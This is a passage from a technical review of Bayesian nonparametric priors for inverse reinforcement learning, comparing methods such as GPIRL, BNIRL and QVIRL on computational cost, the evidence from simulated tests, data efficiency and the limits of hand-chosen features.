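Recent research on sparse Gaussian processes could reduce the kernel's share of the arithmetic. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2026) continues work on fitting these models without matrix inverses. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the value function with a fixed number of inducing points and learns their positions along with the kernel settings. GPIRL keeps the positions fixed, although Levine and colleagues suggested better ways of choosing them as future work. Eliminating the inversion would remove about 40% of the arithmetic for the problem in the first row of the table, but less than 0.1% for the one in the last.

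Inducing points also become harder to place as the number of features grows. A grid with five values per feature takes 625 points with four features and almost 10 million with ten. Bajgar and colleagues considered trainable inducing points for QVIRL but expected difficulty making them dense enough in high-dimensional spaces. In continuous environments, they instead compare the learned rewards with the prior on a sample of states at each training step. This method needs a hand-set weight to balance the prior against the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem would normally fix that balance, so the width of QVIRL's intervals in these environments partly depends on the chosen weight.

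### How far to trust the comparisons

Most of the evidence for these priors comes from the papers that introduced them, and most of it was gathered in small simulated worlds. The main gridworlds had 64 states for DPM-BIRL, 400 for BNIRL and 1,024 for GPIRL and BNP-FIRL. Qiao and Beling's car problem had 60 or 120 states. Problems this small can be scored exactly, but they hide how much computation planning can require, and they usually come with a short list of suitable features.

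The simulated demonstrators often behaved as the tested model assumes, as in the main tests of GPIRL and BNIRL. QVIRL was tested on gridworlds with normally distributed rewards and a Boltzmann demonstrator, which match its assumptions. Its intervals were accurate there, which shows that the approximation works but not that the intervals would be accurate for a person, who may make different kinds of mistakes.

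Tests in which the demonstrator violated the assumptions are more informative. In two objectworld tests, the demonstrators often acted at random, yet GPIRL still needed few demonstrations in Wulfmeier and colleagues' test, and BNP-FIRL outperformed its rivals in Choi and Kim's. These results suggest that a moderately wrong likelihood does not necessarily ruin the learned reward.

Outside tests of these methods come mainly from researchers presenting a rival method. They had little reason to tune the older method carefully, so its good results are stronger evidence than its poor ones. By this standard, GPIRL has the best support, because it matched or beat the newer method in some of the tests by Choi and Kim and by Wulfmeier and colleagues. DPM-BIRL and BNIRL mostly performed worse than their successors, and Katupilla and Lakshminath's new implementation of a model close to DPM-BIRL gave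 mixed results.

Bajgar and colleagues chose the main setting of AVRIL, the earlier variational method, by checking it against the accurate sampler on ten separate worlds. A user could not do this in a large problem. AVRIL still did much worse than QVIRL, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

Experiments with real people avoid artificial demonstrators, but the true reward is unknown. The San Francisco taxi study is the most useful of these because it predicted held-out trips by drivers with their own goals, though composite features did only slightly better than linear rewards. A more decisive experiment would give several priors the same features, likelihood and human demonstrations, then score them in rearranged environments. Levine and Koltun came close by comparing a linear reward and a Gaussian process within one algorithm, but they used simulated demonstrators.

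### Scarce demonstrations and unknown features

A nonparametric prior is easiest to justify when demonstrations are expensive to collect and the designer knows which measurements could matter but not how they combine. Zhou and colleagues list data efficiency as the first advantage of Bayesian inference over ordinary neural networks. With a suitable kernel, one observed choice changes the expected reward of every similar state. GPIRL's results with 24 distances, only two of them relevant, show that the feature list can include many irrelevant measurements.

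More recently, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level in a simulated lunar landing and a highway task with fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested, and its results varied less between runs. It also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, when the other methods were overfitting. However, all the methods reached the demonstrator's level with 15 demonstrations of the landing task or three of the highway task. A better prior is therefore much more valuable when each extra demonstration is expensive, as with a surgeon or a test pilot, than when thousands of recordings already exist.

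A learner can also use its posterior to choose where to request demonstrations, which can reduce the number it needs. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner request up to 30 short demonstrations in gridworlds. QVIRL improved almost as fast as the accurate sampler, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. In the landing task, choosing starting states by QVIRL's uncertainty worked substantially better than choosing at random.

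The case against these priors is strongest when nobody can list the relevant features. If two states have the same listed features, every kernel on those features gives them the same reward, and more data cannot correct this if their true rewards differ. For example, if no feature marks schools, a driver who slows down near them will appear inconsistent. GPIRL would fit the slowing as noise, and DPM-BIRL might attribute it to a second driver. Both could still assign high confidence to their estimates, because their uncertainty covers only rewards that depend on the listed features alone.

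Supplying the raw observations instead leaves nothing out but loses most of the prior's benefit. A standard kernel works poorly on raw images, so the model needs a learned representation, as in DGP-IRL or QVIRL, and learning one requires data or a network design that already suits the problem. With enough varied demonstrations, a plain network can learn the representation and the reward together, so the kernel adds less.
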